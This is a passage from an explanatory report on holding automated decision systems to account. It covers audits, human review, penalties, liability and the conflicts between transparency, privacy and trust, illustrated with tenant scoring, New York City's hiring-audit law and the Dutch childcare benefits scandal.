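A large landlord can also check the score against its own records. Suppose it has 500 past tenants. Of the 100 who scored 70 or more, 12 (12 per cent) missed the rent, compared with 20 (5 per cent) of the other 400, so the score does separate riskier tenants from safer ones. The landlord should then look just below the cutoff. If 11 per cent of the tenants who scored between 60 and 69 also missed the rent, tenants on either side of the cutoff are about equally risky, and the landlord would find it hard to justify doubling the deposit at 70.

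These figures would need careful interpretation, because paying a double deposit may leave a tenant short of money and so cause some of the missed rent that the score appears to predict. A landlord with six flats can't do the calculation reliably, because one unlucky tenant would change the result completely, and so depends on the developer for any evidence that the score works.

Under Colorado's August draft, the landlord must tell the applicant the software's version, its developer and the sources of her data only to the extent that the developer has supplied this information, but it must give reasons regardless of what the developer has supplied. A developer that withholds a detail as a trade secret must cite its legal grounds and still give deployers enough information to comply with the act.

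Before signing a contract, the landlord can test how much help to expect from the developer. It could send three invented applications, including one that wrongly lists somebody else's missed payment, and ask for the scores and the reasons the landlord would have to give in each letter. If the developer can't supply them, the landlord shouldn't expect to get them for a real tenant who has just paid twice the usual deposit.

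## How audits, appeals and penalties hold a deployer to account

An audit examines a system or its records against stated criteria. It can give a landlord evidence beyond the developer's assurance that the tenant score works. Its value depends on who commissions it, what the auditor can see, what the criteria are and who reads the result.

| Kind of audit | Who commissions it | What the auditor can see | Who reads the result |
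|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The developer or deployer | Nearly everything | Its own managers |
| Paid outside audit | Usually the company under examination | Whatever the contract or the law allows | The client, sometimes the public |
| Regulator's inspection, as at Foodinho | The authority | Whatever the law lets it demand | The authority, then perhaps a court |
| Test by journalists or academics | The testers themselves | Only what outsiders can obtain | The public |

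Internal audits can find faults early, but *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that outsiders don't find them credible, partly because companies rarely share the results. Paid outside auditors look more independent, but they usually want the client to hire them again, which can bias their judgment.

The choice of criteria can determine an audit's result in advance. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a reoffending score that American courts use. It found that black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have received a higher-risk score, while white defendants who did reoffend were more likely than black ones to have received a low score. The developer replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both findings were correct. Researchers then proved that when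 two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can equalise both kinds of error across the groups and also mean the same chance of reoffending for each. Either auditors or lawmakers therefore have to choose which criterion to apply.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial software. The city passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion in the city must have an independent auditor test it every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results online and tell candidates about the tool.

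The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

Suppose a tool screens 350 applicants:

| Group | Applicants | Advanced to interview | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 80 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Women | 150 | 45 | 30% | 0.75 |

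If the tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median.

American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 doesn't adopt this or any other minimum. An employer can post a ratio of 0.25 and keep using the tool without violating this law, though it may be violating others.

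The ratio also doesn't cover age or disability, and it doesn't measure whether the tool picked the better candidates. Employers may pool their data with other companies that use the same tool, so an employer whose own ratio is 0.6 could publish a reassuring pooled figure. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the city's rules mostly let the auditor decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

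Few employers have posted audits or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a keen job seeker might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell University students, so employers of shop or warehouse staff may behave differently.

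These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A company that gives a tool's score 40 per cent of the weight and the interview 35 therefore needs an audit, while a company that uses the same tool but reverses those weights doesn't. If neither posts an audit, an outsider can't tell which one broke the law. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

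The published results look suspiciously good. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8, yet auditors in a companion study said that many of the tools they had seen, perhaps most, failed the four-fifths rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8. This doesn't prove that employers hide bad results, but they have a clear reason to. The maximum penalty for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a posted ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case.

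In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which cover July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff made test complaints by phone to the city's 311 information line, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department responsible for enforcement. That department had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations.

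*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that one test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer it was about. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which produced about a fifth of the published bias audits, according to a count reported by AI Audits USA. By their account, the 32-company review was also limited because the department took the names from lists of employers known to have published an audit. It was therefore checking companies that had at least tried to comply, and it missed employers that had posted nothing.

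The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer complaint forms, staff training and demonstrations of the tools, but declined to research why it receives so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. DLA Piper expects stricter enforcement. The department should now handle complaints better, but rejected candidates who don't know about the tool still won't file them.

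Sources disagree about whether the department can investigate proactively. Wright and colleagues say the law gives it no power to do so, while Timko and Schmidt say it can but seldom does. The department may be able to open a case on its own initiative but have no special power to look inside a company first. Either way, a small change to the law would help: requiring every large employer to file a statement saying whether it uses such a tool, and why it thinks the law does or doesn't apply. An inspector could then spot missing or implausible statements. For now, the New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

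Since January 2026, amendments to Illinois's Human Rights Act have required employers to give notice of AI use and barred them from using AI in a discriminatory way (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). The ban limits the results employers may produce with hiring tools, which New York's law doesn't, but Illinois requires no audit that would reveal when an employer has violated it.

### The independent-audit laws of 2026

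Illinois and California passed laws on independent AI audits in 2026, but none of these laws requires a landlord, bank or employer to have its use of AI audited.

| Law | Whom it binds | Main requirement | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of the most powerful models with revenue above $500 million | An outside audit every year | January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | A state agency, and auditors that want an official designation | Criteria for designation, and yearly reports from designated auditors | January 2028 |
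| California AB 1405 | Anyone who sells audits of compliance with state AI law | Registration and independence rules | January 2029 |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the only one that requires an audit. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and addresses catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The developer must give the auditor access to all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted documents, but can require the auditor to read it on the premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's attorney general also gets a redacted copy.

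The audit criteria are weaker than the auditor's access. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the act, which mainly means following a safety framework that the developer wrote. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the audits confirm compliance with the companies' "own standards". A developer with a modest framework could therefore pass more easily than one with an ambitious framework. The developer would still have to publish its framework, so outsiders could criticise it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and the act gives nobody else a right to sue.

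California's SB 813 sets up a class of officially designated auditors, called independent verification organizations, but does not require anyone to hire one, according to the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A company may want an audit anyway, because in a lawsuit over harm from its system, an audit done to an identified standard is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. This gives careful companies some reward for an audit, though careless ones can still skip it.

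Under AB 1405, nobody may sell these audits in California from 2029 without joining a public register, where people can also report an auditor's misconduct. The digest at CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that legislators loosened the bill's independence rules. An early version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit.

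### Asking a person to look again

An audit examines a system across many cases, so a tenant score could pass one and still be wrong about the woman with somebody else's missed payment in her file. She needs an appeal. In Colorado this means asking the landlord for a meaningful human review, which the Colorado General Assembly defined by what the reviewer must have and do. The reviewer must:

- have the authority to approve, change or override the decision;
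- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- have training in how to carry out the review;
- not default to the software's output;
- have enough information to understand what the output is for, its limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

In a review of the doubled deposit, primary evidence would include her bank statements and a letter from her last landlord. An employee has not carried out the review if they only open the score again, or if they agree that the 82 looks wrong but can't change the deposit without head office. The landlord needs enough information to understand the score, but doesn't have to obtain the source code or the model's parameters.

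The definition is demanding, but it doesn't require the reviewer to be independent. The landlord chooses the reviewer and could choose the employee who glanced at the score the first time. The act itself sets no deadline for the review and doesn't make the landlord hold the flat in the meantime. If the reviewer confirms the decision, the applicant can't take the matter to an outside body under the act, although she can complain to the attorney general. In the EU, a person who receives a solely automated decision can demand human intervention, contest the result and then complain to the data protection authority.

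Coloradans may also be able to opt out of profiling before a decision is made. Davis Wright Tremaine point out that the state's older privacy law gives people this right when profiling is used for decisions about housing, jobs, credit and similar services. A company must honour the request if the processing is solely automated or a human merely reviews it, but may refuse if a human is more closely involved. The law applies mainly to companies that handle the data of at least 100,000 people a year, so it wouldn't bind the landlord with six flats.

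### Whether reviewers catch the software's mistakes

The hardest condition to meet is that a reviewer must not default to the output, because people often follow a machine's advice without intending to. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 27 radiologists, who read 50 mammograms alongside ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggested one was right, but only about 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from about 82 per cent to about 46 per cent. All of them had the primary evidence in front of them, so giving the landlord's employee the bank statements may not be enough to stop them defaulting to the output.

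Reviewers can also adopt a system's biases. In a 2025 experiment by Kyra Wilson and colleagues, 528 people chose candidates for various jobs with the help of a simulated AI model. Without it, or with an unbiased version, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the model favoured one race, they also favoured that race up to 90 per cent of the time.

A 2020 study by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues is more encouraging. A technical fault had given staff at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the wrong risk scores for some families. The staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it sometimes required a supervisor's approval. They were experienced workers making real decisions, and they had information the score didn't reflect, including what the caller had just told them.

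Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested in 2023 whether people defer to software more than to a human expert who gives the same advice. In three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants, they found no evidence of this. In the second, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from software or from an expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern, possibly because a national scandal over biased benefit decisions had just made them wary. If people defer to advice whatever its source, replacing the software's advice with a colleague's wouldn't solve the problem.

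The timing of advice seems to matter. Ujué Agudo and colleagues found in 2024 that faulty advice reduced people's accuracy less if they had formed their own judgement before seeing it. A landlord could easily apply this by giving the reviewer the applicant's file without the score, asking what deposit they would set, and only then showing them the score. The landlord could also occasionally include an invented applicant with an obviously wrong score to see whether the reviewer noticed.

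Most of these experiments tested people who were using the software routinely. A reviewer should do better on an appeal, because the applicant has said which payment isn't hers and the reviewer doesn't have to search the file for an unknown mistake. An applicant whose file is accurate but whose score is unfair can't point to a wrong entry, and the evidence gives her less reason to expect that a reviewer will notice the unfairness.

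### Penalties and who can seek them

If the landlord ignores the request for a review, the applicant needs someone who can make it act. The laws differ a good deal on who that is and what they can do.

| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | What the affected person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2026 act | The attorney general alone | $20,000 per violation | Complain to the attorney general, but not sue under the act |
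| New York City's Local Law 144 | The city's consumer and worker department | $1,500 per violation per day | Complain to the department |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | National data protection authorities | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | Complain, and sue for compensation |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 and the main deployer duties | National market surveillance authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Complain to the authority |

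The EU limits are the higher of the two figures, except that under the AI Act a small company faces the lower.

Colorado's penalties could add up because the state's consumer protection law counts each affected consumer separately. A landlord that sent no explanation to 50 applicants could in theory owe $1 million. In practice it would probably owe nothing the first time. If the attorney general thinks the landlord can still put a violation right, the attorney general must send a notice and wait 60 days before taking action. The landlord could avoid a penalty by posting the 50 letters on day 59, but an applicant who turned down the flat because of the deposit would get her explanation after somebody else had moved in. The notice period is reasonable for a small business that has misunderstood a new law, but it also lets a landlord wait for the notice before complying.

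The attorney general can skip the grace period for a landlord that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly, and the provision for it expires on 1 January 2030.

If the attorney general's office is too busy to bring a case, the applicant can't bring it herself. She could still sue for housing discrimination, but she has no remedy of her own for the failure to send a letter, which isn't discrimination. In the EU she could complain to the data protection authority and go to court if it did nothing with her complaint for three months. She could also sue the landlord for compensation, but she would have to show that the violation had harmed her.

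Businesses resist private lawsuits because the damages can become excessive. An Illinois law of 2008 lets people sue companies that collect their fingerprints or face scans without consent, for $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. When the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that every scan could count as a separate violation, the restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it might owe its employees more than $17 billion. Legislators limited the damages the next year. But the same law had also led to a $650 million settlement from Facebook, when no public authority had forced the company to pay anything comparable to people in Illinois. A legislature could keep some of this private enforcement and still limit damages by allowing individual claims only for actual losses, such as the extra month's deposit.

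Europe's large maximum fines are a poor guide to what companies actually pay. Foodinho's €5 million fine was a fraction of the limit. No authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 50 of the AI Act in the four months since it took effect. That isn't surprising, since the Foodinho case took nearly two years from the inspectors' first visit.

### Dividing the blame between developer and deployer

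When a court finds discrimination, it has to decide who pays. Colorado's 2026 act requires courts to divide the fault. Suppose a court awards a tenant $10,000 and finds the developer 70 per cent responsible, because its score was biased against her ethnic group, and the landlord 30 per cent responsible, because it ignored complaints. The developer owes her $7,000 and the landlord $3,000.

If the developer has gone bankrupt, she may get only the $3,000. Some legal systems avoid this through joint and several liability, which makes each wrongdoer liable for the whole sum and leaves them to divide it among themselves. Colorado's act doesn't create such liability beyond what existing law permits.

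The developer is liable under this part of the act only if the landlord used the score in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed or otherwise provided for. A landlord that sets deposits with a score meant for something else is therefore responsible for the result. This gives landlords a reason to read the developer's instructions, but it also gives developers a reason to write narrow instructions and keep selling to customers they suspect will ignore them.

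Under older federal laws the question is still open, and the main case is *Mobley v. Workday* in California. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and was turned down every time. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers.

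Workday argued that the employers made the decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly handed it the job of rejecting candidates. She dismissed the plaintiff's claim that Workday discriminated on purpose, but not the claim that its tools rejected some groups disproportionately. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim if they had applied through Workday since September 2020 and been rejected. Workday had told the court that its software was used to reject 1.1 billion applications in that period. In July 2025 she extended the group to include people assessed by HiredScore, a product Workday had bought. The rulings did not decide whether the software discriminated, which Workday denies.

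The agent theory matters because a developer can see a pattern that no single employer can. If a tool turns down slightly too many older applicants at each of a thousand companies, each company may have too few cases to notice. New York's audits wouldn't reveal the pattern either, since they don't cover age. A lawsuit can reveal it because the court can order the developer to hand over its data, but it took more than two years from Mobley's complaint before others could join.

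### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters over their childcare benefits. If a parent had missed a small payment towards the childcare or couldn't produce a receipt, the authority often reclaimed the whole year's benefit, which could run to tens of thousands of euros. Families lost their homes and fell into debt.

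From 2013 the authority also used a machine-learning model to score benefit applications for the risk of error, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Until 2018, the model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. According to a 2021 report by Amnesty International, the officials were not told why an application had received a high score.

A good deal of the information needed to stop this existed years before anyone used it.

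| When | What somebody knew | Who knew it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2018 | The model used nationality | The tax authority | Kept using it |
| March 2017 | The authority had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them | Its legal adviser Sandra Palmen, and the managers who received her memo | The managers set the memo aside |
| August 2017 | The authority had treated 232 families too harshly | The National Ombudsman, and anyone who read the published report | The authority paid no compensation for more than two years |
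| Until October 2019 | Parents were losing everything over small mistakes | The highest administrative court, which heard their appeals | Upheld the demands |
| December 2019 | What the authority had recorded about individual parents | The tax authority | Gave some parents files full of blacked-out pages |

Parents had a right to appeal, and the court had the power to overturn the decisions. It upheld them because it read the law as requiring full repayment, and it did not change that interpretation until October 2019. The Ombudsman had understood the problem two years earlier but could only make recommendations. The plainest account of the problem was in Palmen's memo, which Parliament did not see until 2020.

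People outside the normal procedure brought about the consequences. A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, kept bringing cases for the parents and found documents that contradicted what the authority had told the courts. Journalists at RTL Nieuws and *Trouw* published what they learned, and two members of Parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept questioning ministers. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed ministers, officials, Parliament itself and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021, having already promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim.

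The legal penalties were much smaller. In December 2021, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality. The fine moved money from one part of the state to another. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation, partly because Dutch law protects state bodies from prosecution for their official tasks.

The model was only part of the cause. The repayment rule did most of the financial damage, and human investigators chose many of the families without the model's help. An audit of the model in 2014 could have quickly found that it used nationality as an input, which might have spared some parents an investigation. Parents who were still investigated would have had to repay everything over a missing receipt, because the audit would probably not have covered the repayment rule, which officials applied after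 the model produced its score.

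## Where the demands conflict

Transparency doesn't always help accountability, though more openness would have made the Dutch tax authority easier to hold to account. A company can use a warning to escape blame, and people may leave things out of a report if they know it will be public. Both aims can also conflict with applicants' privacy and with a company's wish to keep its scoring rule secret. Some of these conflicts are unavoidable, while others result from how a legislature wrote its law.

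### Warnings that shift the blame

A notice tells a rental applicant that software may affect her deposit, but it can also give the landlord an excuse. Suppose the notice also says that scores sometimes contain errors and that applicants should check their credit reports first. If her deposit then doubles because someone else's missed payment was recorded as hers, the landlord can say it warned her. A notice meant to protect her has let the landlord shift responsibility for its data onto her.

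Air Canada made a version of this argument after its chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt in 2022 that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying. The airline said he could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, because customers have no reason to trust one part of a website more than another, and ordered the airline to pay him about C$800.

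OpenAI had more success with a warning. In 2023 ChatGPT answered a journalist's question with a made-up embezzlement claim against Mark Walters, a radio host. Walters sued for defamation in Georgia, and in 2025 the judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong. The judge's other grounds included that the journalist hadn't believed the claim. OpenAI had warned the journalist but not Walters, so the developer of a rental score might similarly argue that its warning to the landlord protects it against a lawsuit by a tenant who never saw the warning.

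Disclosure can also make people behave worse. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in which people guessed the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen the jar close up. Some advisers earned more if the guess was high. When the guessers were told this, those advisers exaggerated more, and their average suggestion rose from about $20 to about $24. The guessers allowed for only part of the exaggeration, so they did worse than people who weren't told. A landlord that has posted a notice may likewise feel less obliged to check its scores, although nobody seems to have tested this.

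A legislature can avoid most of this conflict by stating in the law that a notice doesn't reduce any other duty. Colorado's act does this for discrimination claims, but that wouldn't cover a misplaced payment.

### Human review as a way out of disclosure

A rental applicant benefits from a careful reviewer, who may catch a mistake, and from an explanation, which helps her find one herself. California doesn't require businesses to provide both, because its rules on automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) don't cover decisions with enough human involvement. A landlord that hires a good reviewer therefore doesn't have to tell the applicant about the software.

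Colorado's presumption of material influence makes it harder to avoid the law this way, and business groups object that it discourages review. Crenshaw argues that if the landlord has to send an explanation whether or not an employee studied the file, it has less incentive to pay for the employee's time. In their joint comment *On Pre-Rulemaking Considerations* (2026), the privacy organisation EPIC and the consumer groups CFA and Fairplay take the opposite view. They want the law to cover decisions that software guides even when a person makes them, and they reject an exemption for a human "rubber stamp".

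SIFMA's *Comments on the Proposed Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) asks the department to loosen its "substantial factor" test, so that other information need only have played a significant role in a decision, rather than a "significantly larger" one. If the landlord's employee weighed the score and the applicant's bank statements equally, the statements would have played a significant role but not a larger one. SIFMA's wording could therefore exempt a score that was half the reason for the doubled deposit.

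Besides proposing that human review replace disclosure in one situation, SIFMA wants businesses to be able to refuse human review of some high-volume decisions, such as rejected job applications, if they clearly disclose the criteria. Each proposal has a practical argument, but a legislature that accepted both would let deployers choose whichever duty cost them less.

This conflict is avoidable. Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation even when a person made the decision with help from a high-risk AI system. A legislature that wants to reward careful human review could lower the penalty for mistakes when deployers provide it, while keeping the right to an explanation.

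A reviewer can also end up taking the blame for a system they barely control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The charge had some basis, because the driver had been looking away from the road, but federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture. A landlord could similarly give an employee 400 files to review, then dismiss them for spending six seconds on one. To prevent this, the law should keep the duty on the landlord and treat the employee's workload as part of the evidence.

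### Frank reports and public reports

Publication lets outsiders check what a company knows about its software, but it also gives the company a reason to learn less, or at least to write less down. New York employers had this incentive when they paid for bias audits and then declined to post them. If a landlord has to publish its employees' doubts about a score, it may stop asking employees for their doubts.

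Aviation has dealt with this problem for fifty years. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over the programme.

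1. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA a report of something that went wrong.
2. NASA's analysts may call for more details. They then remove the person's name and anything else that could identify them.
3. NASA adds the report to a public database and sends out alerts about urgent hazards.
4. If the FAA learns of the mistake from another source, it normally imposes no penalty, provided that the person reported it within ten days and hadn't broken the rules deliberately.

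The programme has received more than two million reports. It doesn't protect people who report crimes or accidents, so the promise of leniency mainly covers mistakes that hurt nobody.

A similar programme for scoring software could be useful. One letting agent's remark that a score seems to penalise students proves little, but thirty such remarks from different landlords would give a regulator a reason to investigate. The comparison is limited because a pilot shares the danger with the passengers, while a landlord loses nothing when a tenant overpays. The tenant also has a claim for money she has already lost, and leniency for the landlord could come at her expense.

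American law on air crashes suggests a compromise. Claimants suing for damages can't use the official investigators' conclusions about the cause, but they can use the facts the investigators gathered. In the doubled-deposit case, a court could see the log, the score and the cutoff, while an employee's frank comment to the safety programme stayed confidential. The landlord would still have to answer for what it did, and its staff could speak more freely about why things went wrong.

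### When honesty costs trust

A company that discloses its use of AI may be trusted less than one that says nothing. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), the best-known study of this problem, reported 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Participants reported how much they trusted people or organisations that disclosed using AI for a task, or others that did not. The tasks included analysis, communication and creative work, and those doing them ranged from supervisors and professors to investment funds.

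The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that disclosure consistently lowered trust, by 16 per cent for professors who used AI in grading, 18 per cent for companies that used it in advertisements, and 20 per cent for graphic designers. Schilke and Reimann's explanation is that people saw using AI as not quite a legitimate way to do the job. Trust still fell when the disclosure was reworded or made compulsory, though it fell less among participants who liked technology.

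The professor example is the closest to the rental case, because a student is also waiting for someone's judgment. But most participants were rating their trust in an imagined person, and nobody's home was at stake.

Later studies have found the penalty in some settings but not others. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust* (2026), an experiment with news articles, readers answered a questionnaire about trust and were offered a subscription. Trust and subscriptions fell only when the disclosure was detailed, though about two-thirds of participants preferred the detailed version. In *LLM or Human* (2026), machine-learning experts trusted research summaries more when they knew that a language model had helped write them. Many regarded disclosure as a professional norm, and those who weren't told who had written a summary focused on looking for signs of AI. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI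 in Denmark and Romania* (2026) notes that results for advertising are mixed and that the studies it reviews used only American, Dutch and British samples.

Hiding AI use can damage trust more than disclosing it: Schilke and Reimann found a larger loss of trust when a third party exposed the use. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026) describes a similar problem with partial disclosure, based on reviews on Steam, a game store that requires developers to disclose AI use. Players gave no credit to developers who disclosed AI-generated sound but not the AI-generated images that players could see.

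This deters concealment only if exposure is likely. If one hidden use in ten comes to light, exposure must harm a landlord more than ten times as much as disclosure would before disclosing is the better choice. Long et al., in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, found that readers of professional-quality health messages didn't suspect AI when nobody mentioned it. An applicant who receives an ordinary letter about her deposit probably won't suspect it either. A disclosure law without inspections may therefore harm mainly the landlords who obey it.

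Lower trust isn't always bad, however. In the news experiment, readers checked the sources more often after either kind of disclosure. The notice could likewise make an applicant trust the landlord a little less, but also lead her to check her file, find the wrong payment and get her money back.

### Detailed logs and private lives

An inspector needs a detailed record to reconstruct a decision, but data protection law bars organisations from keeping more personal data than their purpose requires. This principle, called data minimisation, protects applicants from leaks and from later uses they never expected. The landlord's log would hold data even on applicants who never moved in.

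The two demands conflicted in a lawsuit over ChatGPT. The New York Times and other publishers had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where users had asked for deletion. The order covered most consumer accounts, so it affected the private conversations of hundreds of millions of people who were not parties to the case.

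OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended in September 2025. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and restricted who could see them. OpenAI objected to this too, because people may reveal who they are in the text of a chat.

The publishers could work with a sample because they wanted to know how often something happened. A random sample of 10,000 chats is enough to estimate a percentage to within about one point. The rental applicant needs the record of her own score, and a sample of other people's records won't help her. A court or legislature can therefore ask for samples when investigating a pattern, but must require individual records where people may contest individual decisions.

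Even then, the landlord does not need to keep everything. It needs the rental history and credit score that the software received, but not necessarily a copy of every bank statement. It can store names separately, limit who may open the log, and delete each record when the deadline for complaints has passed. EU data protection law allows organisations to keep data they need for legal claims, which narrows the conflict.

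A tamper-evident log adds a difficulty, because deleting a record breaks the log's hash chain. The usual solution is to store the applicant's data outside the chain, which contains only a hash of her data combined with a long random number. The random number again prevents guessing. When the data is due for deletion, the landlord deletes both it and the random number, and the remaining hash reveals nothing useful about her.

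The log also records what the landlord's employees do. A viewing time of six seconds is useful evidence for the applicant, but a manager could use the same figures to monitor how fast each employee works. The landlord could limit this by routinely checking averages and opening an individual's records only after a complaint.

Totals are often enough for public reporting. EPIC, CFA and Fairplay point to California's companion chatbot law, which requires operators to report how many times they referred users to crisis services but excludes from those reports anything that identifies a user.

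### Bias tests that need sensitive data

The landlord can't check whether its score disadvantages an ethnic group without knowing, or guessing, which applicants belong to it. An applicant may reasonably not want the landlord to know. The Dutch tax authority held the nationality data it would have needed to test for bias, and used them as an input to its risk model.

American credit law handles this conflict differently depending on the type of loan. Lenders generally may not ask applicants for a car loan or credit card about their race, but mortgage lenders have to request this information and report it. As a result, researchers can compare how mortgage lenders treat different groups, while for other loans they usually have to estimate applicants' race from surnames and addresses.

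Such estimates can hide part of a disparity. Suppose two groups are the same size, and the landlord doubles the deposit for 30 per cent of one and 20 per cent of the other. If the estimate puts one person in five in the wrong group, whatever their deposit, the rates will appear to be:

- first group: 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 20 = 28 per cent
- second group: 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 30 = 22 per cent

The gap shrinks from ten points to six. If the mistakes are related to people's deposits, for instance because mistakes are more common in poorer neighbourhoods, the estimate could also exaggerate the gap.

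Airbnb has tried keeping the sensitive data away from the people who make decisions. An outside contractor looked at names and profile photographs and recorded which race a host would probably perceive. Airbnb's analysts used these labels only for statistics and couldn't link them to individual accounts. The company reported that in 2021, guests perceived as Black succeeded in 91.4 per cent of their attempts to book, compared with 94.1 per cent for guests perceived as white. The method suits a company with millions of bookings, but a landlord with six flats would have too little data to learn anything from it. The developer of the score that the landlord uses would have to run the test on data from many landlords.

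The EU's AI Act originally allowed only developers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data in such tests. The 2026 amendments moved the rule to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to other AI systems. The organisation must show that other data, such as artificial or anonymous records, would not be enough. It must also restrict access, not share the data with other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The rule covers specially protected data such as ethnicity, health and religion. Age and sex fall under the ordinary data protection rules, which are less strict.

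This is a sensible compromise, but applicants have to trust the landlord to follow it. Those who fear discrimination have the most to gain from an accurate test, but may also have the best reason to leave the ethnicity question blank.

### Trade secrets and disclosed scores

Businesses object to telling people their scores mainly because competitors could use the information to copy a model and dishonest applicants could use it to get round the model. Crenshaw, for the US Chamber of Commerce, argued in October 2026 that disclosed scores could help people reverse-engineer a model's logic. The Chamber wants deployers to disclose the categories of data behind a score instead of the score itself. It also wants disclosures to name only categories of data sources, partly because tracing each source could expose trade secrets or security arrangements.

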